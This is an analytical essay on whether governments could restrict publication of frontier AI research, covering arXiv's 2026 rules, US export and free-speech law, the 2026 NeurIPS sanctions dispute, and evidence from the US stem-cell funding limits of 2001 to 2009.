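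In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that do not exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Moderators document the evidence, the author can appeal, and after the ban the author must get work through peer review before returning to arXiv (Maruccia, 2026). Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

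Since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month. Papers that moderators refuse count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time, but a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Submissions in October were 4% higher than in September. One month is a weak test, and the limit was aimed at a small group of very prolific authors.

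These rules keep out weak, fraudulent and mass-produced papers. They would hardly hinder a careful paper, by experienced authors, on a dangerous technique:

| Rule | Effect on a careful paper describing a dangerous method |
|---|---|
| Prior peer review for computer science surveys and position papers | None, since the paper reports new results |
| Personal endorsement | None, if the submitter has posted in that section before |
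| Full English text | Authors may need a translation, which also makes the paper easier to read abroad |
| One-year ban for unchecked AI output | None, if the authors check their text |
| Two submissions a month | At most a wait of a few weeks, or a co-author submits |

Prior peer review would be the most useful of these controls to a government, because someone other than the author must approve a paper before it becomes public. But arXiv applies it to the papers that contain the least new information.

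arXiv also left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 and became an independent nonprofit, with Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, as its founding members. Physics Today (2026) reports that it did so for funding and autonomy. arXiv expects donors abroad may prefer a standalone body to a US university, especially while universities are under pressure. The US government can no longer press arXiv by threatening its host's grants. But the new organisation is a Delaware corporation with its staff in New York, so US law still applies to it.

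### An order to refuse a class of papers

The US government would need legal authority to order arXiv to refuse papers on how to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The most obvious source is export control law, which covers technical knowledge as well as goods. But the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports with both civilian and military uses, do not apply to unclassified information that is already published, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. The exclusion also covers manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them, but not some encryption software.

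A second exclusion covers fundamental research. The regulations define this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The policy behind the exclusion comes from a 1985 presidential directive, which said that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify the work where national security requires control.

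The Commerce Department could rewrite its regulations to limit publication. It could not easily rely on the president's emergency economic powers, because Congress has largely barred using them to restrict "informational materials" such as publications. Funding agencies could more simply forbid publication as a condition of a grant, but a university that accepted the condition would lose the fundamental research exclusion for that project and might then need licences before some foreign students could work on it. The condition would not affect private companies without federal grants.

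By contrast, the present government is proposing to make researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) post a preprint by the time they submit to a journal, according to UA.News' *US National Institutes of Health proposes mandatory preprints*, which again relays Nature. Only 19% of the papers that the agency helped fund in 2024 had a preprint. The NIH considers arXiv one of four suitable servers.

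The order would then have to survive the First Amendment. US courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping a publication before it appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and appeals courts later treated encryption source code as a form of speech. The best precedent for the government dates from 1979, when a federal judge barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As Smith and Sandbrink note, the act's 1946 predecessor had made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until the government declassified it, and the 1954 act kept that category. Congress has passed no such law for AI. The injunction also achieved little, because a newspaper printed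 similar material some months later and the government dropped the case.

The First Amendment does not stop arXiv from choosing to refuse papers, as the biology servers did. Officials could therefore ask arXiv to refuse papers, but they could not lawfully threaten it, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on their behalf.

If arXiv did agree, or lost in court, its moderators would have to recognise the papers. This is harder than spotting a computational prediction about COVID-19, because a technique that makes training cheaper may appear in a paper about optimisation, chips or statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 42,000 monthly submissions, or 420 papers, were forbidden, and that a program caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. It would catch 378 forbidden papers, miss 42 and flag about 830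 permitted ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes. Moderators would have to check some 1,200 papers a month to find those mistakes.

Real screening programs may do worse. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each paper three times and measured how well the scores agreed, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones are presumably more consistent, but an author who knows the rule can still reword an abstract to get past it.

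If arXiv refused a paper, its authors could post it elsewhere. HAL belongs to the French public research system, Zenodo to CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), and ChinaXiv to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An order to arXiv would not bind any of them. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. After arXiv stopped taking unreviewed survey papers, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to post them there. After arXiv refused to exempt an independent researcher from its endorsement rule, the researcher published an objection to the rule on Zenodo as an *Open Letter* (2026). New servers also keep opening, such as AiraXiv (2026), which accepts papers by human and AI authors.

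All of that posting was legal, so it is weak evidence of how authors would behave if the law bound them personally. A French server would not protect a US professor who faced prosecution for publishing, but it would protect authors abroad, and institutions outside the United States produce about seven-eighths of the world's AI papers. An order that bound only arXiv could therefore move many papers to other servers without stopping any research. An order that also bound US authors would stop some of them from publishing but leave most of the field free to do so.

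An order to arXiv would also not cover the code and model weights that many authors release. Much of the code is on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and the weights are mostly on Hugging Face, a US company. The government would need separate orders for these sites, and both have Chinese alternatives, such as Gitee for code and Alibaba's ModelScope for models. Conferences also control who can publish with them, and in 2026 NeurIPS had a dispute over institutions under US sanctions.

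A moratorium would not recall papers that are already public, so foreign competitors would keep everything the field had published before it began. arXiv offers authors several Creative Commons licences that let anyone copy and repost a paper, and it has agreements with two outside digital preservation services. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that the server does not delete preprints because search engines and other services index them, leaving lasting traces.

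### Delay, and the authors' own choice

An order could slow researchers down even if many papers still got out. arXiv is useful because it has nearly everything in one place, on the day it is ready. A researcher who had to search a dozen servers, or wait for a journal, would learn of results later and miss some altogether. The NIH's internal analysis found that biomedical manuscripts typically take at least seven months to be published after submission to a journal. AI conferences are probably faster, but a delay of even a few months could matter if the leading laboratories are nearly level.

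Servers could also act together. According to Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*, Smith and Sandbrink suggested that there are few enough prominent preprint servers for them to agree that if one flags a paper, none will post it until it has passed peer review. *Biosecurity dual use screening project proposal*, a post on an online forum, quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that arXiv and the biology servers "already communicate regularly" and that dual-use screening happens to an extent. Such an agreement might work quite well for biology, since the main servers share a view of what a dangerous pathogen is. It would be harder for AI, because the servers would need a common definition of a dangerous paper, and ChinaXiv would have little reason to accept an American definition written to slow Chinese laboratories.

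The delay also hurts students and small groups, at home and abroad, who depend on arXiv, more than large companies abroad, which can pay staff to follow every server and reimplement what they find. US researchers would lose easy access to the same papers. A refusal can even draw attention to a paper. The forum post gives the example of an angry author who puts a rejected article on Twitter, where it goes viral. The delay would probably lower the leakage rate a little for a year or so, mostly by slowing weaker groups, and would have less effect on the few that can train frontier models.

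Smith and Sandbrink conclude from the spread of preprints that oversight has to come earlier, when someone plans or funds the research. Once a manuscript exists, its author has the most control over it and can post it in an afternoon or never. Companies use that control routinely. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They had told the US government beforehand, and the statement didn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. arXiv had no part in the decision, and its rules would not have barred the papers.

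University researchers have less reason to withhold findings, since they need publications to get jobs and grants, and any co-author can submit a paper. Withholding a finding also doesn't stop others from making it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory may well find them too, in a country where nobody has asked it not to publish.

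## The 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions at the NeurIPS conference

Conferences are easier for a government to control than preprint servers, because the organisers choose which papers to accept and usually answer to one country's law. The NeurIPS Foundation, a nonprofit in San Diego, runs the conference, so NeurIPS has to follow US sanctions wherever it meets. In March 2026 the foundation published a rule that seemed to exclude some of China's best-known technology companies from that year's conference in Sydney. It withdrew the rule four days later, before submissions had opened.

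The rule appeared on 23 March in the handbook for authors. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It also linked to a US government website where authors could look up institutions.

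### Which institutions the rule would have excluded

The link led to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. Its strictest list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) list, and US organisations may do almost no business with anyone on it. The tool also searches milder lists, including one of Chinese companies that the Treasury links to China's military or surveillance industries. That list bars Americans from trading the companies' shares, but not from reviewing their papers.

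The companies at the centre of the dispute were on the investment list. The Wire China names Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and Reuters adds the chipmaker SMIC. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) also mentions two universities under US sanctions, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University. Both universities are on a separate Commerce Department export restriction list, which the OFAC tool does not search, so the link would probably not have excluded them.

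| US list | What it restricts | Chinese examples | Under the link of 23 March | Under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings | About 873 entities | Barred | Barred |
| Military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading in shares | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii | Barred | Allowed |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports | Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Probably allowed | Allowed |

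Tang (2026) gives the figure of 873 in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. The Wire China describes the SDN list as one for drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but judging by that figure it appears to be much broader, so the corrected rule still bars many Chinese organisations. Some coverage confused the lists. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article puts Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the SDN list. If that were right, the later correction would not have helped them.

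The Wire China understood the March rule to cover collaborators of the listed companies as well. On that reading, a university researcher who had written a paper with a Huawei engineer would have had to submit it elsewhere, even though no US agency had listed the university. The corrected rule similarly covers anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to be affiliated with an SDN.

US law may not require even the narrower rule. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* states that the law strictly prohibits reviewing, editing or publishing the work of an SDN. But in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under US embargoes, and journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could continue reviewing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. That decision concerned countries rather than listed organisations,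 so it may not protect a conference that reviews an SDN's paper. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have mentioned whether the organisers had asked OFAC for waivers.

### The boycott

The China Computer Federation, a professional society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. It called on NeurIPS to "restore equal rights" to all institutions and on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers, according to a report by The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. It also asked them to withhold academic services such as reviewing, according to Caixin Global. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal.

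On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Reuters reported that CAST would redirect the money to domestic conferences or to international ones "that respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". CAST also decided that papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 would no longer count as qualifying research in applications to its funding programmes, except for papers that a Chinese academic society had evaluated. These measures would matter most to university scientists, since large companies pay for their own staff to travel and have less need of CAST's grants.

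Individual researchers also declined to work for the conference. Caixin Global reported that Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, both of the Chinese company Tencent, declined senior roles. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also refused, calling the policy absurd.

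A refusal to review could have hurt NeurIPS quickly. In 2025 it had 21,921 technical reviewers, about one for each submission, according to NeurIPS, and each paper needs several reviews. If two-fifths of the reviewers left and the number of submissions stayed the same, each remaining reviewer would have two-thirds more work. If two-fifths of the authors left as well, the workload would return to normal, but the conference would lose two-fifths of its papers. Two-fifths is a hypothetical figure, but a plausible one, since China already had more authors at NeurIPS than any other country. In 2025 Tsinghua University replaced Google as the institution with the most papers there.

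### The reversal and its precedents

NeurIPS gave way on the same day that CAST announced its measures. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS posted a statement on X soon after CAST's announcement. In it, NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with the foundation's legal team and limited the restriction to the SDN list. On its website, NeurIPS (2026) apologised and denied that it had intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required. It described the corrected policy as consistent with its past practice and with that of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large US-based publisher of computer science.

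The organisers' explanation that the wider rule was a mistake is plausible. The foundation gained nothing from it, and the corrected page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. But the response to an accidental rule can still show who has bargaining power. The organisers would probably have corrected the mistake eventually after a few complaints. With the largest group of authors threatening to leave and reviewers already refusing, they did it in four days. The foundation could retreat because the law had not required the wider rule. If Congress had ordered conferences to turn away Huawei's papers, the foundation could not have met the boycotters' demand and would have been in a much worse position.

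The IEEE faced a similar dispute in 2019. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals, although they could still submit their own. Chinese academics protested strongly, and the IEEE dropped the restriction within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified that the export rules did not require it. The Star describes this as a publisher being forced to back down. But like NeurIPS, the IEEE had restricted more than the law required, so it could legally reverse its decision.

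The 2004 ruling affected authors in five countries that contributed little to engineering research compared with China, yet the restriction still ended. A country that contributes more research may get a faster answer, but a publisher's interest in avoiding an unworkable rule also matters.

Organisations that fear a penalty often stop more than the law forbids. A computer science professor at a leading US public university told The Wire China that "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". If an AI moratorium were worded unclearly, universities and publishers would probably halt some legal work at first. A study that attributed the whole fall in domestic research to the law would then include some losses that clearer guidance could have prevented.

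### Whether the papers went elsewhere

In April, after NeurIPS had apologized, CAST was still refusing to count papers from the conference, according to The Wire China, and it does not appear to have changed its position since. It is unclear whether the China Computer Federation formally ended its boycott. The federation had demanded equal treatment of all institutions, but the corrected rule still excludes SDNs.

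Authors had to decide by 4 May, when abstracts were due. One researcher at a Chinese university, whose co-authors worked in several regions and companies, told The Wire China that the choice was difficult. Another Chinese scientist, who had served as an area chair (a senior organiser of reviews) at NeurIPS, said that many peers would not submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. This was one person's impression of what peers intended several weeks before the deadline.

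As of early December, no count of 2026 submissions or acceptances by country appears to be public, so nobody can yet compare China's share with its 2025 share. The total number of submissions would be a poor substitute, because overall growth could hide a loss of Chinese papers. The Transmitter reports that submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, or about 18% a year. At that rate, 2026 would bring about 25,400. If Chinese authors wrote two-fifths of those papers and a tenth of those authors stayed away, NeurIPS would lose about 1,000 papers and still receive a record number.

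Other signs are weak, but they do not suggest a collapse. NeurIPS received 477 proposals for workshops (smaller meetings within the conference), which it called a significant increase on 2025. It accepted 102, up from 63 the year before. Its organising committee still lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Neither fact is much evidence about papers, because workshop organisers come from many countries and CAST's measures were aimed at papers and travel.

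A better test would compare the change in China's share at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 with the change at a similar conference. The comparison conference would need a deadline before 23 March, as ICLR 2026 had, because later conferences may have received the papers that Chinese authors withheld from NeurIPS.

Even a clear fall could have more than one cause. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI research partnerships between China and the United States peaked in 2019. She sees two clusters forming, one around each country. Visa restrictions and US investigations of scholars of Chinese heritage had also discouraged joint work long before the handbook came out.

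Chinese authors had few equally prestigious venues that were free of US rules. The ACM is based in New York and follows the same sanctions law, and authors based in China accounted for 40% of its some 40,000 articles in 2025. CAST and other national bodies therefore approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences in April about making those conferences more competitive, according to the former area chair. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on NeurIPS's own organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

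Moving to Chinese conferences would change where researchers get credit and who reviews their papers, but not where they do the research. Foreign laboratories could still read most of it, since researchers can post preprints. The larger effect would come later, if Chinese conferences became good enough to build a career on. The next US restriction would then hurt Chinese researchers less, and the threat of a boycott would be more credible.

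### Sydney, Paris and Atlanta

In 2026, NeurIPS meets in three cities for the first time. The main site is Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Paris and Atlanta from 9 to 13 December. Sydney has 48 of the 102 workshops, Paris 28 and Atlanta 26. Of the 13 invited speakers, six are in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta, according to NeurIPS.

NeurIPS describes its use of satellite sites as an experiment meant to give people around the world a fair chance to attend a very large conference. Each accepted main-track paper guarantees one place at a site the organisers assign. Authors state a preference, and if a site fills up, the organisers allocate its places partly at random, taking need into account. The satellites build on a 2025 pilot, when the conference met in San Diego with a second site in Mexico City. CSPaper, an online forum for researchers, attributes that second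 site, which had room for about 500 people, to US visa problems and overcrowding.

The sites do not seem to be a response to the sanctions dispute. Sydney was already the venue when the handbook came out, and although the organisers presented the satellites in their April newsletter, NeurIPS traced them to the previous year's pilots. The sites help authors who cannot enter the United States but not institutions on the SDN list, because the foundation is still a US organisation and its rule applies to papers presented in Sydney or Paris as much as in Atlanta. Australia also has its own sanctions list, and NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* directs attendees to both lists.

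Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that holding conferences outside the United States seemed "the natural solution to a lot of problems". Moving the event alone would not exempt the foundation from the sanctions rule, and other researchers suggested moving the foundation itself out of US jurisdiction. The foundation did not have to consider this in March, because changing a link was enough. But if a moratorium barred US organisations from reviewing papers on frontier AI, the foundation would have to refuse those papers or re-establish itself abroad, and if it moved, its US staff and reviewers might still be breaking the law.

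## US limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 to 2009

The NeurIPS dispute ended in four days, too quickly to affect any count of research. The US limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research lasted from August 2001 to March 2009, and several teams have counted the papers written during that period. They disagree about whether US research fell behind and, if so, by how much. None of them measured how much of any lost work moved abroad.

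### What the rule changed

A stem-cell line is a population of cells, grown from a single embryo, that can keep dividing indefinitely in a laboratory. Deriving a new line destroys the embryo. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress passed in 1995, barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, so nobody could use a federal grant to derive a line even before Bush took office.

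Government lawyers under President Clinton concluded that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could still fund research on stem-cell lines that others had derived without federal money. The NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and invited proposals, but the Bush administration put the proposals on hold before the NIH made any grants. Bush's rule of 9 August 2001 then allowed federal grants only for work on existing lines, and did not restrict other sources of funding.

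Whether the 2001 rule was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. It brought the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells. But it was a cut compared with what scientists expected from the Clinton guidelines, because it excluded every future line. Furman and colleagues explain that the older lines were also of limited medical use, since most carried contamination from the mouse cells on which laboratories had grown them.

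The federal government spent little on human embryonic stem cell research, about $24 million in 2005 out of some $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. By 2008 it was spending $88 million a year. Private funding seems to have roughly matched federal funding in the years after the announcement, though nobody has precise figures.

### A fall, then a recovery

In June 2001, the NIH wrote a report on stem-cell science for the administration. Furman and colleagues took as their core papers the 16 on human embryonic stem cells that the report listed as important and that they could find in a citation database. As a control, they used 51 core papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that, like the isolation of human embryonic stem cells, dates from 1998. They treated each citation as research that built on the core paper. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the new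 papers that cited each core paper and sorted them by whether the contact author was in the United States.

Furman and colleagues' main estimate is a ratio that compares US with foreign citations to the stem-cell papers before and after the policy, adjusted for how the same comparison changed in RNA interference, the control field. A ratio of 1 means that the United States kept up with other countries in stem cells as well as it did in RNA interference. The ratio was 0.49 in 2001, 0.43 in 2002 and 0.40 in 2003, then rose to 0.67 in 2004 and 0.79 in 2007, by which time it was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Over the whole period, they estimate that US output was 35 to 40% below the expected level.

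The figure for 2001 is odd because the rule came in August and, by the study's estimate, a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Most papers of 2001 therefore describe work done before the rule. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. This is possible, since laboratories may have waited to see what Bush would do, but none had lost a federal grant for this work because none had been awarded. The ratio had also dipped to 0.64 in 1999, although that estimate was only weakly significant. Some of the gap may have had other causes.

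The result also depends on the control. When Furman and colleagues used neighbouring papers from the same journals as the core papers, the ratio was 0.54 for 2002–2003 and 0.78 for 2004–2007, close to the main result. When they used research on adult or animal stem cells, it was 0.64 and then 1.05, so the gap vanished after 2003. They distrust this second control because laboratories could switch from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. But switching would increase US work on those cells and so make the gap look larger. The smaller gap suggests that US scientists were losing ground in stem cells generally, or that they did unusually well in RNA interference, where they had written 34 of the 51 core papers.

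Output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading US universities, which recovered almost completely after 2003, and by 46% at other US institutions, which recovered less. The leading universities could raise private money, but it took time. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, which began making grants of nearly $1.8 million in 2005 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Papers by US authors alone fell the most. Papers that US scientists wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then kept pace.

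### How much of the gap was movement abroad

Furman and colleagues measure US stem-cell research against foreign research, so their ratio exaggerates the US decline if any work moved abroad. Using RNA interference as a comparison field corrects for worldwide trends in science, but not for extra stem-cell papers published abroad because of the rule.

If research moves abroad, comparing US output with foreign output overstates the US decline. Suppose that without the funding limits, the United States and the rest of the world would have produced equal amounts of stem-cell research, as they roughly did from 1998 to 2000. If the United States loses a fraction f of its output, and a share L of that loss reappears abroad (the leakage rate), the measured ratio of US to foreign output is r = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + Lf). The true US decline is therefore f = (1 − r) ÷ (1 + Lr).

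| Period | Measured ratio | US fall if nothing moved (L = 0) | US fall if everything moved (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 0.41 | 59% | 42% |
| 2004–2007 | 0.71 | 29% | 17% |
| 2002–2007 | 0.59 | 41% | 26% |

The 2002–2007 ratio therefore fits either a 41% fall in US research that other countries did not offset or a 26% fall that they offset completely. The two estimates are closer together if the rest of the world did more research than the United States, but the ratio still can't distinguish between them.

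The same regression also gives an estimate for research abroad. From 2002 to 2007, foreign citations to the stem-cell papers were 1.08 times what the control field predicted. Given the US ratio of 0.59, this implies a leakage rate of about 0.2 if US and foreign research were equal in size. But the 95% confidence interval for the 1.08 runs from about 0.56 to 2.1, well wide enough to include both 1.00 (no leakage) and about 1.26 (complete leakage).

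### Counts that show no lasting fall

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted stem-cell papers directly and reached a different conclusion. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, they identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 in the Scopus database. The US share was 34%, compared with 29% for other stem-cell research over the same years and 34% for RNA interference. They concluded that, after an early lag, the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of US research in the field.

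That early lag has little effect on the US share of papers over the full twelve years, because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the total. Most of the papers come from years in which Furman and colleagues also find a recovery, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, disagree more sharply. They counted only papers that report original experiments with the cells, leaving out reviews, commentary and work on ethics. US groups wrote 185 of the 449 papers from 2002 to 2006, or 41.2%, and 714 of the 1,716 from 2007 to 2011, or 41.6%. US papers averaged 12.6 citations a year, compared with 9.5 for all papers. Löser and colleagues say this "clearly refutes" a relative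 decline in US productivity.

The constant US share rules out a decline that kept getting worse. But the funding rule was in force throughout the first period and the early part of the second, so the constant share can't show what the share would have been without the rule. Löser and colleagues say the policy might have delayed US output after 2001. Their annual counts are too small to settle that. In 2003, for example, US groups wrote 14 of the world's 31 experimental papers.

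Another objection is that RNA interference may be a poor control. Any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, whereas human embryonic stem cells were scarce, hard to keep alive and required special training. This is a fair objection, but the direction of the bias is unclear. An easy technique may spread abroad faster, which would lower the US share of the control field and hide a US loss in stem cells. It may also favor a country with as many laboratories as the United States, which would raise the US share of the control field and exaggerate the loss.

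In 2007 scientists learned to turn adult human cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. Governments hardly regulated these cells, yet the US share of papers on them fell from 67% in 2008 to 49% in 2011 as other countries caught up, according to Löser and colleagues. An early leader's share can evidently fall quickly without any restriction, so a falling US share in embryonic stem cells would not by itself have proved that the rule did harm.

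### Deriving new lines

The rule should have most affected the derivation of new lines, because it made every new line ineligible for federally funded research. Federal money already could not be used to derive lines, but the rule also made new lines less useful. A US laboratory that derived a line in 2002 could not offer it to colleagues who depended on NIH grants.

Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem*, divided 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 into research on deriving cell lines, on how the cells turn into other types, and on medical applications. The US share of derivation research fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. Its share of research on how the cells turn into other types rose throughout, from 25% to 33%. In derivation, China and the United Kingdom each gained about 17 percentage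 points in 2002–2005 and South Korea gained 8, but all three later lost some of the gain.

The fall in the US share of derivation papers looks like what the rule's critics predicted, but it is based on very few papers. The US published two in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If it had kept its 25% share in the second period, it would have published nine, four more than it did. Moon and Cho calculate a 0.02 probability that the US would have done so badly in derivation by chance, given its share of the whole field at the time. The pattern is probably real, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

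Moon and Cho cite a count by other researchers, who found that only 21 of the 78 lines approved for federal funding were fit for use and that laboratories actively used just four. They use this count to answer the possible objection that US scientists derived fewer lines because they already had enough.

Foreign co-authors appear on 26 of the 37 US derivation papers (70%), compared with 37% of US papers on how the cells develop and 23% of US papers on RNA interference. This suggests that US scientists sought partners abroad for the work that was hardest to fund at home. But both US derivation papers from 1998–2001 also had foreign co-authors, so the pattern may have begun before the funding limits.

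### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing 16 core papers, 1996–2007 | RNA interference, at home and abroad | 35–40% below expectation, mostly in 2001–2003 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, 1999–2010 | Shares of other stem-cell research and RNA interference | 34%, compared with 29% and 34% |
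| Löser and colleagues | 2,165 experimental papers, 2002–2011 | First five years against last five | 41% in 2002–2006, 42% in 2007–2011 |
| Moon and Cho | 993 papers by subfield, 1998–2008 | Other subfields and RNA interference | Derivation share 25%, then 14%, then 27% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as stem-cell research. Moon and Cho, drawing on earlier work by Löser's group, report that the US share of papers citing Thomson's 1998 discovery declined under Bush, while its share of papers that derived or used the cells held up. Many of the citing papers, such as reviews and studies in neighbouring fields, did not use embryonic cells, and US authors may have written fewer of those. However, there were so few experimental papers before 2004 that counts of them are weak evidence for the years in which Furman and colleagues found the largest gap.

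The studies also use RNA interference differently. Moon and Cho find that the US share of RNA interference research fell from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–2008, while its share of embryonic stem-cell research, the restricted field, rose from 22% to 31%. But the United States had only 14 stem-cell papers in the earliest period, too few for a reliable starting point. Furman and colleagues have far more data for those years because they count citing papers.

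Overall, the evidence supports a short delay in US research that was strongest in derivation and mostly over by the middle of the decade. I put less weight on the exact figure of 35 to 40%.

### State money and foreign partners

State governments replaced some of the federal money. California's $3 billion programme, the largest, aimed mainly to make scientists less dependent on the NIH, according to *A Bulwark against Trump's Stem Cell Ban*, an opinion article in Scientific American. The programme created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to judge grant applications much as the NIH does. In 2007 states provided $250 million for research on these cells, according to Vakili and colleagues, nearly three times what the NIH spent the following year. But Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the money that states had approved had become research grants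 by 2007.

Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005 or 2006 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey), two that began in 2007 or 2008 (Maryland and New York) and the remaining states. The three groups followed similar trends until about 2007. Papers from the early funders then rose steeply and papers from states without funding fell, while the two late funders fell behind and then recovered. California ended up with 30% of US papers and Massachusetts with 12%. The similar earlier trends make it plausible that state funding caused the later differences, although states with strong laboratories were also more likely to vote for funding.

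State money came too late to explain the start of the national recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for the first years. Growing federal spending on the approved lines could also have helped.

International collaborations are harder to interpret. From 2002 to 2010, US stem-cell scientists co-wrote papers with colleagues in permissive countries at 3.9 times the rate they did with colleagues in restrictive ones. The ratio was only 1.5 in other stem-cell research and in RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues suggest that US scientists may have collaborated abroad as a hedge against the limits at home.

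But permissive countries also had far more potential partners. They produced 54% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, while restrictive countries produced 11%, a ratio of 4.9. In other stem-cell research the shares were 43% and 28%, a ratio of 1.5. A US scientist choosing partners at random from those working on embryonic cells would have had a ratio near 4.9, so the ratio of 3.9 does not indicate a special preference for permissive countries. The high rate of foreign co-authorship in derivation, and the finding by Furman and colleagues that joint papers kept pace after 2001, are better evidence that US scientists used partners to get around the limits.

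Part of the apparent US recovery may also reflect restricted work that foreign partners did. Vakili and colleagues credit a joint paper to every country involved, so a paper counts fully as US output even if an Israeli laboratory derived the cells that a US laboratory studied.

### Countries that restricted the work itself

The US rule left research on human embryonic stem cells legal. Vakili and colleagues class 34 countries as flexible and ten as restrictive, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. The restrictive countries typically banned this research while allowing research on other stem cells, though some made exceptions. Germany, for instance, let its scientists use existing cell lines but not derive new ones.

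| Countries | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |

The restrictive countries' share of embryonic stem-cell papers was less than half what would be expected from their share in the other fields. It is not surprising that this gap is far larger than any lasting effect on the United States, because no donor or state government could pay for work that was illegal.

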